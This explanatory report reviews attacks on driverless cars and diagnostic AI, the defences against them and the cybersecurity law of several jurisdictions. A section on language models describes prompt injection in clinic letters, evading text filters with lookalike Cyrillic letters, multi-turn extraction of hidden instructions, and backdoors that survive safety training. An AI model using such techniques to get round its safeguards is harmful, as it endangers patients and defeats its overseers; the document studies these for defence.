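*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a program called ProVerif to check another framework, UniSUF. The analysis assumed an attacker who could read, change and delay every message between the computers involved, and found no way for this attacker to install altered or outdated software. It covered only a model of the design, so a programming mistake in a real car could still let an attacker in. It also assumed that the car already holds a trustworthy master certificate.

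Analyses of Uptane show why such checks are worthwhile. Hagen and colleagues report that one analysis rediscovered all five of Uptane's known weaknesses and found six new ones. Another showed that a "freeze" attack becomes possible if programmers leave out the expiry checks. The attacker keeps presenting old update information as current, so the car does not detect that a repair exists.

Signed updates also take up bandwidth. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) explains that each control unit in an Uptane car signs a report of its software version, and the main computer bundles the reports for the carmaker's server. The bundle grows in proportion to the number of units, which can exceed 100. A larger bundle slows updates but doesn't delay steering or braking.

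### Comparing the satellite position with the road

Signatures can also protect satellite positioning. Europe's Galileo system now adds cryptographic proof to its civilian signals, but most vehicles' receivers cannot process it. Until they can, cars have to compare the reported position with other evidence.

In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to recognise whether a car was turning left, turning right, going straight or standing still. Each model received four seconds of camera images along with changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate. If the satellite positions implied a right turn while the car was turning left, the detector raised an alarm.

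The researchers recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and then falsified the satellite positions in the recordings. Both models caught all ten wrong turns and all 20 clips in which the false position moved while the car stood still. When the false position stood still and the car moved, they caught 53 and 56 of 60 clips. The wrong-turn result is not conclusive, because a detector that catches only three in four wrong turns would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

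The main drawback is delay. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres during a four-second clip, and the model then needs about half a second on a powerful server. The system reduces computing by running the model on only 14% of clips. It is fast enough to detect a diversion but much too slow to prevent a swerve.

The detector is not designed for a false position that drifts slowly sideways, or for false data that agree across all the sensors. It would also miss JackZebra, the attack that diverts a car with patterns on a screen. JackZebra does not alter the satellite signal, so the reported position matches the turn the car actually makes.

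Comparing readings from several sensors could expose more attacks, but Khan and colleagues report a lack of defences that do this. The comparison would also raise false alarms, because cameras, lidar and radar disagree in fog, glare and heavy rain even without an attack.

### A monitor for the booked route

A monitor that compares the car's movements with the booked route could catch JackZebra after the first wrong turn, even though each small steering error that Sun and colleagues induced looks harmless by itself.

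The monitor needs the route from the passenger's booking, sent through a channel that the driving model can't alter, and a position from a source that the attacker hasn't falsified. If it relies on the car's satellite receiver, a spoofer can make a diverted car appear to be on course. Motion sensors are a useful second source because a screen on the vehicle ahead can't change the measured turning rate. When Aldeen and colleagues removed the camera images, their models still identified 82 to 86% of manoeuvres, down from 95% with the images.

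An intruder in the dispatch system could falsify the destination before the monitor receives it. A copy of the original destination on the passenger's phone would expose the change, but an empty car has no passenger. The monitor must also allow for road closures and awkward pick-up points, or it will flag ordinary detours.

Tests of this idea are still basic. *Safe2Hail* (2026), a prototype for ride-hailing trips, raised an alert during a simulated route deviation but could no longer track the trip when satellite positioning was switched off. Roadside sensors don't need satellite positioning. The University of Minnesota's *Researchers urge ‘digital guardrails’ to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks* describes a project that used them to detect unusual driving without any data from the vehicles. The sensors cover only the streets where a city has installed them, and a fault could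 also cause unusual driving.

### Recognising an attack by its effects

A computer in the car might also detect an attack from its effects on steering and processing. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured these effects on small robotic cars that used a camera to follow a track. They made ten runs for each attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

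The table gives average results for the main attacks. Steering deviation is in the robot's own units, and a higher frame-rate loss means the car processes fewer images per second.

| Condition | Steering deviation | Added processing time | Frame-rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | None | None |
| False steering commands | 0.72 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Altered images, one calculation | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
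| Altered images, ten calculations | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Dropped images | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | −7% | −4% |

False steering commands and projected lines changed the steering but put almost no load on the computer. Dropped images slowed the system but barely changed the steering. A monitor could use these differences to choose a response, such as rejecting an extreme steering command or discarding outdated images.

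The differences are less dependable than they appear from the averages. For false steering commands, the results varied about as much as the average itself. The processing load in the fourth row was huge because the researchers computed the altered images on the car's own processor. An attacker who prepared a patch elsewhere would not cause this load. An overheating processor can also lose frames without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested no defence, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate.

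A clinic can monitor its diagnostic AI in a similar way, by tracking the share of patients the AI reports as sick. If the clinic screens 200 patients a month and 20% normally have the disease, it should expect about 40 positive results, and chance will often move that number by five or six. If an attacker suppressed 20 positive results, the drop would be hard to explain as chance. The clinic would probably not notice five missing positives, and it certainly would not notice one from a targeted patient.

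### Signatures on medical images

A scanner can sign an image immediately after creating it. Its software reduces the image to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and signs the hash with a secret key. The archive, the AI and the radiologist's computer can each check the signature. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a place for the signature.

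Having the scanner sign each image would expose both added tumours and invisible pixel changes made after signing. It would have revealed any change made by the small computer that Mirsky's team hid between a scanner and the archive. It does not help if the attacker controls the scanner's own computer, because the scanner would then sign the false image. An image taken through a camera lens with a patch on it also gets a valid signature. A dishonest doctor can alter a skin photograph undetected before uploading it unless the camera signs it first. The AI's result needs its own signature, or an intruder can change that instead.

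Computing a signature usually takes a second or less, even for a large scan. False alarms are a bigger problem, because routine changes such as compressing an image or removing the patient's name can invalidate the signature. Many older scanners may not sign images. A hospital that rejects unsigned images can't use those scanners, but accepting unsigned images lets an attacker simply delete the signature.

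### Limits outside the language model

A language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data by itself, but the surrounding software can help. For example, one model could read a letter from another clinic and return only fixed fields, such as a drug, a dose and a date. It could not order anything, and program code would check the fields before passing them on. A sentence planted in the letter could still falsify a field, but it could not start a new action. The drawback is lost detail, since a surgeon's advice to stop a drug only if bleeding occurs may not fit any field.

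Goh and colleagues recommend a further check, outside the model, whenever the model tries to use a tool or another system. The check blocks any action beyond the model's permitted tasks, as the fixed drug list is meant to do in Utah's prescription pilot. This stops a manipulated model from ordering a forbidden drug, but the model can still make a harmful choice within the limits, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer.

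Having a clinician approve each important change takes time. If a hospital's model proposes 300 medication changes a day and each review takes 30 seconds, clinicians will spend two and a half hours a day on reviews. Quicker reviews would save time but catch fewer harmful changes.

Goh's team also suggests screening all inputs for signs of prompt injection. Screening can block familiar phrases, but it may flag legitimate instructions in doctors' letters. The team acknowledges that its recommendations as a whole still need testing in real health care.

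### Random audits and a way to withdraw the model

Random audits are useful because they don't require anyone to know what an attack looks like. Suppose software clears 1,000 X-rays a day without human review, and an expert rereads 5% of them, which takes 50 minutes at one minute each. If the expert recognises half of the manipulated X-rays they reread, the first one they catch will be, on average, the 40th manipulated X-ray. Rereading 10% would lower that average to the 20th, but would take the expert 100 minutes a day.

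The audit should draw mainly on cases the software cleared, since specialists usually see the ones it flags anyway. A separate system has to choose the cases, or an intruder could keep manipulated ones out of the sample. The expert should read the original image without seeing the AI's answer, to avoid automation bias. An audit is poor protection against an attack on a single patient, and it can't expose a false scan that also deceives the expert.

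Once an audit finds a problem, the hospital needs to switch the model off quickly and send its cases to people. It also needs a record of which model version produced each result, so that radiologists know which scans to reread. Switching the model off limits the damage from a backdoor or a poisoned model but does not help patients who have already missed treatment.

Retraining the model may not repair it. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors in language models survived three common kinds of safety training. Replacing the model with one from a clean source is safer.

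Rollback protection would reject last month's version, the obvious replacement, so the maker has to sign the old software again under a higher version number, whether it runs in a car or a hospital. The maker should practise this before an emergency. It must also decide who may order a withdrawal. Requiring two people to agree makes it harder for one intruder to shut down the service, but delays the response to a real attack.

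### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops every attack in a published collection may still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. An attacker with a copy of a detector can try variations in private and use only one that works. Suppose each variation has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector. The attacker then has a 64% chance of finding one that works within 20 attempts, and a 95% chance within 60.

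Attackers can use knowledge of how a detector works to evade it. Serag and colleagues describe detectors that identify a car's control units by tiny differences in their timing or voltage. An attacker can imitate the timing. Voltage changes with the environment, so the detector has to keep updating its reference values, and an attacker can slowly corrupt those updates until the detector classifies the false signal as normal.

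Text filters have the same weakness. Goh and colleagues describe replacing a few letters in a forbidden question with lookalike Cyrillic letters. They also cite an experiment in which attackers tried to extract the hidden instructions of ten language models. The average success rate rose from 17.7% to 86.2% when the attackers used several turns of conversation, so a test with a single message would have made the models look much safer than they were.

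A fair test therefore gives the testers the defence's design, including the thresholds for its alarms, and lets them adapt their attacks. Against the satellite detector, they would change the false position just slowly enough to avoid triggering the model. Aldeen and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest running the model at regular intervals even when nothing seems to have changed. That would require more computing and might still leave a slow attack undetected for a while.

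Some defences lose little when the attacker knows how they work. A signature protects an image as long as the key stays secret, even if everyone knows the method. Similarly, an attacker may know that a hospital audits a random 5% of its cases without knowing which ones. Testers should still look for ways around these defences, such as stealing the key or tampering with the random selection.

### The stopping dilemma

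A system that halts whenever it detects a possible attack gives attackers an easy way to halt it. A clumsy attack that triggers the alarm is enough, even if it couldn't take control of the car or falsify a diagnosis convincingly. In the robot experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, dropped images occasionally caused timeouts that triggered emergency protocols, and some large steering changes made the system switch to a cautious mode. These reactions may have prevented a crash, but they also let the attacker interrupt the drive.

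False alarms would cause many stops even without attackers. If each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily driverless rides in California includes ten turns, and a monitor wrongly objects to one turn in 1,000, the fleet would get about 510 false alarms a day. That assumed error rate is much lower than that of the detector tested in Alabama, which misjudged about one clip in 20.

The decision to stop the car depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm each choice causes. Let p be the chance that the car is really under attack, H the harm if it continues under attack, and S the harm from stopping. If stopping prevents all of H, it is the better choice when p × H is greater than S, that is, when p is greater than S/H. If stopping on a fast road causes a tenth as much harm as an uninterrupted hijacking, more than one alarm in ten must be right to justify it. At a quiet kerb, S is much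 smaller, so a weaker suspicion justifies stopping.

This calculation fails when the attacker wants the car to stop, because responding to a correct alarm then completes the attack. It also treats each car separately, although many cars stopping at once can do more harm than the same number stopping at different times.

The table compares four responses to a suspected attack.

| Response | Driverless car | Diagnostic AI |
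|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends a diversion, but may block traffic or leave passengers in danger | Prevents further false results, but patients wait |
| Slow down | Leaves more time for checks and shortens braking distance, but the car may still follow a false route | Holds results for a second check, but urgent findings arrive late |
| Continue on local judgement | Keeps the car moving if the operator's servers are compromised, but fails if its own software is | Keeps a clinic working with a verified local copy, but the copy may contain the same backdoor |
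| Hand over to a person | Helps with a false route, but is too slow for a swerve and can overload remote workers | Works well if the original image is genuine and enough readers are available |

A car's response should depend on which part seems to be affected. If it loses contact with the operator, it can use its own sensors and stored map to reach a safe place to stop. If only the satellite position looks wrong, it can slow down and rely on lidar and the map. If it is on the wrong street, it can pull over and ask the passenger. If the driving computer appears compromised, it makes sense to stop at once, but a separate braking system has to do this because the computer may not carry out the command.

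An operator can also keep one alarm from halting the whole fleet. It could let a single car stop on one warning but require two independent signs of attack before stopping hundreds. During a real attack, however, some cars would keep driving while staff looked for confirmation.

In a clinic, handing over to a person is usually the best response because most patients can safely wait a few hours for a result. Staffing limits how much work can be handed over. If software normally clears 600 X-rays a day by itself, switching it off adds ten hours of reading a day at one minute per image. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use up staff time and delay other patients' results.

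If a hospital suspects that someone has manipulated the AI's priority list, radiologists can read scans in order of arrival and let emergency doctors move urgent patients forward. Some urgent cases would wait longer than with a working AI, but an intruder could no longer move a scan showing a brain haemorrhage to the bottom of the list.

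## What does the law require?

Most rules in force in December 2026 are aimed at attackers who break into a system. They deal much less with attackers who mislead a system through what it sees or reads, and few require more of a company once it removes the driver or the doctor. The European Union's AI Act addresses both issues, but its requirements for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

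The table compares six of the main rules. An outside check means that someone other than the company examines its compliance.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers manipulated inputs | Outside check | Demands more as human oversight falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | In force in the EU and Britain, among others | Some | Yes, including sample tests | No |
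| China's standard for automated driving | Issued, applies from July 2027 | Not in the published summaries | Yes, including tests | Partly |
| California's permit conditions | In force | False commands only | Mostly the company's own certification | Yes, a link to a remote operator |
| US rule on Chinese and Russian vehicle technology | In force for software from model year 2027 | No | Mostly the company's own declaration | No |
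| US device law, section 524B | In force for new applications | Not by name | Yes, mainly of documents | No |
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 15 | Postponed to August 2028 for medical devices | Yes, by name | Yes | Yes |

### Security approval before a car goes on sale

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a car model before the maker can sell it. Countries in a 1958 UN agreement write common rules for approval and recognise one another's approvals. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the rules on cybersecurity. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, these rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

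A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures by which it finds, treats and monitors risks. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. For each model, the carmaker must then assess all the risks, including those from suppliers and outside servers, and must add protections and test them. The authority also tests a vehicle, alone or with the carmaker, concentrating on the highest risks. Once the cars are on the road, the carmaker must watch for attacks, report at least once a year, and make sure investigators can analyse an attack afterwards.

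The outside tests are a strength, but the regulation doesn't specify how many are required or how skilled the simulated attacker should be. It is similarly vague about repairs, which the carmaker must make "within a reasonable timeframe". The authority would have to decide whether the 18 months Volkswagen took to start fixing the ID.4 was reasonable.

An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider. They include dishonest staff with access to the servers, SQL attacks, stolen update keys and malicious messages on the CAN bus. These cover most of the steps in Kaspersky's audit. The annex also lists some manipulated inputs, such as false satellite messages, interference with sensors and a magnet held against a sensor in the gearbox.

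The annex's main remedy for false satellite messages is to require the vehicle to verify every message it receives, but most receivers can't verify civilian satellite signals. If a listed remedy is unsuitable, the carmaker has to find another. The annex suggests elsewhere that comparing data from different sources could help against attacks on sensors.

The annex doesn't mention adversarial patches or misleading signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a printed sign leaves these intact. But the carmaker must also assess "any other relevant risk", which gives an authority grounds to ask about patches and signs. Authorities share their assessment methods and can comment on one another's. If they can't settle a disagreement, a UN working group agrees on an interpretation that all of them must apply, so a strict reading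 could become binding.

The regulation sets the same duties for a family car and a robotaxi. A careful risk assessment should still rate a brake failure as a higher risk if nobody is in the driver's seat.

### Updates and the standards behind the rules

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. It requires the carmaker to have a second certificate, for its update procedures. The carmaker must protect updates against tampering, keep track of the software in its cars, and check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

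These duties matter for driving models too. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, one document on AI in cars treats a retrained model as a new version, which the carmaker has to validate again and deliver under Regulation 156. This doesn't prevent a carmaker from sending a malicious update itself, which is the gap that the EU's supply-chain assessment identified.

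ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard that explains how to do the work Regulation 155 requires. Using it, engineers list what an attacker might want to reach, trace the possible paths, rate the harm and difficulty of each, and decide what to do about the risk. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, says the standard closely matches the regulation and names ISO 24089 as the nearest equivalent for software updates. Neither standard is compulsory under the regulations. Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's experts should know.

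Regulation 155 also requires carmakers to manage security until the last car of a model leaves the road, which could be decades after production ends. It is less clear how authorities would enforce this. Another document on GlobalAutoRegs contains a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on which authority they concern.

The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement, so neither regulation binds carmakers there. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity, and the federal road safety agency's advice on the subject is voluntary. A US robotaxi company that sells no cars in Europe can therefore operate without an authority ever testing its security, though the agency can require a recall if a security flaw makes a car unsafe.

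### The UN's new rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules aren't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

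Alvarez (2026) reports in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* that the rules will require manufacturers to have independently audited safety management systems and to present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring cars in use than on tests with a pass mark.

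Not having a fixed list of test attacks helps against attackers, because such a list would soon be out of date and carmakers could prepare for exactly the attacks on it. But the result depends heavily on whether the auditors know what to ask. An auditor unaware of attacks like JackZebra, which uses a screen on the vehicle ahead to divert a car, may accept a safety case that ignores them.

The draft is also unclear about remote workers. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs for separate definitions of monitoring, assistance and intervention. The distinction matters because a Waymo worker can normally only advise a car, while a Tesla worker can drive one at low speed.

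Under another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should report any threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit, even if nobody has yet broken into the unit. The proposal would also delete manipulation of the driving system's control channel from the description of reportable incidents. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers and authorities could still read the reporting duty more broadly.

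A parallel text covers countries outside the 1958 agreement, including the United States and China. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put this text into effect through its own rulemaking. In January the US representative said the United States intended to publish the draft for comment, an early step towards a rule. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

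### California's conditions for a permit

California fills part of the gap in US law through its permits. Hong reports that manufacturers must show they can safely monitor, update and maintain their fleets while complying with federal cybersecurity guidance. This makes guidance that is voluntary elsewhere in the country mandatory for manufacturers operating in California. Manufacturers must also certify that their cars can defend against, detect and respond to cyberattacks, intrusions and false vehicle control commands.

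A forged braking command clearly falls under that wording. A misleading road sign probably doesn't, because the car's own software issues the wrong command after reading it. When issuing permits, the state also relies on the manufacturer's certification rather than staging test attacks itself.

California also requires a car without a driver to have a communication link to a remote operator, who can tell passengers what is happening. The link restores some oversight, but it gives attackers another connection to target. The rules also don't require enough operators per car to prevent a backlog like the one in the San Francisco power cut.

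### Chinese technology and the Polestar decision

A US Commerce Department rule completed in January 2025 restricts the use of technology linked to China or Russia in connected cars. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives it. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, according to The Blaze's *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), an opinion piece.

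In June 2026 the department refused to let Polestar sell its 2027 models in the United States. Polestar is based in Sweden but controlled by interests associated with the Chinese group Geely and its founder. Polestar may still sell its remaining older models and service customers' cars. The Blaze attributes the decision to the restrictions on technology from countries considered a security threat, and doesn't report that anyone found a flaw or a backdoor in a Polestar.

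Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, also comes from a Geely company, Zeekr. Waymo says the vehicles arrive without connectivity hardware or driving sensors and that it installs its own in Arizona. It also says that Zeekr can't communicate with the cars or send them updates. If that's true, the Ojai differs from a Polestar in the way that matters most under the rule.

But a car contains many other control units. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who has criticised Waymo's remote assistance, wants independent experts to examine the vehicles. Waymo says its vehicle platforms undergo rigorous security audits, but The Blaze found no public evidence that the complete car has been independently tested.

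A bill from Senators Elissa Slotkin and Bernie Moreno would go further and restrict cars made in China, whatever technology they contain. It passed a Senate committee in July but stalled in September, when Senator Rand Paul objected that its limit of 15% Chinese ownership could shut out Mercedes-Benz. By early November it had not become law. Neither the rule nor the bill would address attacks that deceive a car's sensors from the roadside.

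### What a Chinese robotaxi must do without a connection

On 30 July 2026, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, finalizing a draft that followed the Wuhan outage. It covers Level 3 cars, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which need no one to take over within their permitted conditions. It will apply to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

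According to 凤凰网科技, the draft completed in June required a car to cope by itself when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but the published summaries don't repeat that requirement. According to the summaries, a Level 4 car in an emergency should stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. If authorities treat a lost connection as a minor failure, stopping in the middle lane of a ring road would be hard to defend.

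Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a compliance check that begins with a review of the manufacturer's procedures and safety documents. Independent organisations will then test the car on closed courses, on roads and in simulation. The car must perform at least as well as a competent, attentive driver. However, neither the review nor the tests necessarily cover attacks on the car.

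China handles security in separate standards. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models, lists mandatory standards for cybersecurity and software updates, which have applied to newly submitted models since July 2026. In November a standards committee published draft guidance on the information security of AI in cars. Manipulated inputs would fit its scope, but the guidance would not be mandatory.

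Legal duties depend partly on how much a person still does. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. Some cities require more of cars that have no driver. Under Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect in October, each remote safety officer normally supervises one car, or up to three with approval. Staff must also reach a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Each of Waymo's remote workers serves many more cars, but only answers requests.

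A draft revision of China's road traffic law could give manufacturers another reason to protect their cars against manipulation. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible unless it proved that the automated system was not involved. A company whose car ran a stop sign because of a patch would struggle to prove that. The legislature published the draft in August and had not enacted it by late November.

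### US rules for diagnostic devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications for medical devices since March 2023. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to a cyberattack, which includes almost any new diagnostic AI. The manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also supply updates and have procedures that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

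LumineticsCore received its authorisation in 2018, so section 524B did not apply to that decision, but it would apply to a later change that needed a new application.

Section 524B doesn't mention altered images or planted text, but the FDA's cybersecurity guidance fills in some of the detail. The agency issued the final version in September 2023, added a section on 524B in June 2025, and reissued the document in February 2026 to match new quality rules. The guidance recommends that manufacturers model the threats to a device, test it by trying to break in, and report how independent the testers were. A separate January 2025 draft on AI in medical devices is more specific and lists poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model as threats to consider.

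FDA guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions and delays. The FDA mostly reviews the manufacturer's documents and test results rather than trying to hack the device. Section 524B sets the same duties for autonomous and assistive software, but reviewers can ask for more evidence about a device that works without a doctor.

### Chatbots and Utah's exemption

Whether the FDA regulates a medical chatbot depends mainly on its intended use. Software meant to diagnose or treat a disease can be a medical device, while software that only gives general health information usually isn't. Congress exempted some programs that give recommendations to health professionals, if the professionals can independently review the reasons for those recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

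By that reasoning, a chatbot that assesses a patient and renews a prescription looks more like a device than a reference book does. But *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, April 2026), an opinion piece, called it an open question whether the FDA should regulate Doctronic's system as a device. If the system isn't a device, section 524B doesn't apply to it.

Utah's AI office can waive the state's laws on unprofessional conduct for a company in its test programme, but it can't waive federal device law. The state's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require FDA approval before the service expands.

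The agreement's conditions include monthly reports and malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard. Under its schedule, doctors review fewer renewals as the pilot proceeds. The Next Web also objects that the office's task is to encourage AI, so it may not be the best judge of safety. The office considered Mindgard's test of Doctronic's public chatbot, but a rule that reduces human review could also require a new adversarial test of the actual service at each stage.

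### What Europe will require from 2028

Europe's medical device law already requires manufacturers to protect software against unauthorised access. An independent organisation designated by a government, called a notified body, must assess most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The AI Act classes software that needs this assessment as high-risk and adds further requirements for it. Those requirements mostly don't apply directly to cars, which vehicle law covers instead.

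Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, results or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Invisible changes to an X-ray clearly belong in the last group, but a convincing false tumour is harder to classify because the model may read the altered scan correctly.

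Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a device that reports results on its own should need stronger measures than one that assists a radiologist. The article doesn't require a person to review every result, so a manufacturer might argue that audits and a stop button are enough, but auditing 1% of cases can miss hundreds of manipulated ones.

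The notified body will check these requirements when it assesses the device. How well this works against attackers will depend on whether the body asks for tests that simulate attacks or accepts the manufacturer's account of its protections.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission had also proposed to stop applying them directly to medical devices and to regulate AI through device law instead. Even if the duties remain unchanged, a product already on sale before the deadline will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly.

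An insurer's software may not count as a medical device if its only purpose is to decide whether to pay for removing a mole. In that case, none of these device rules would cover the software, even if a dermatologist altered a photograph to get it to approve payment.
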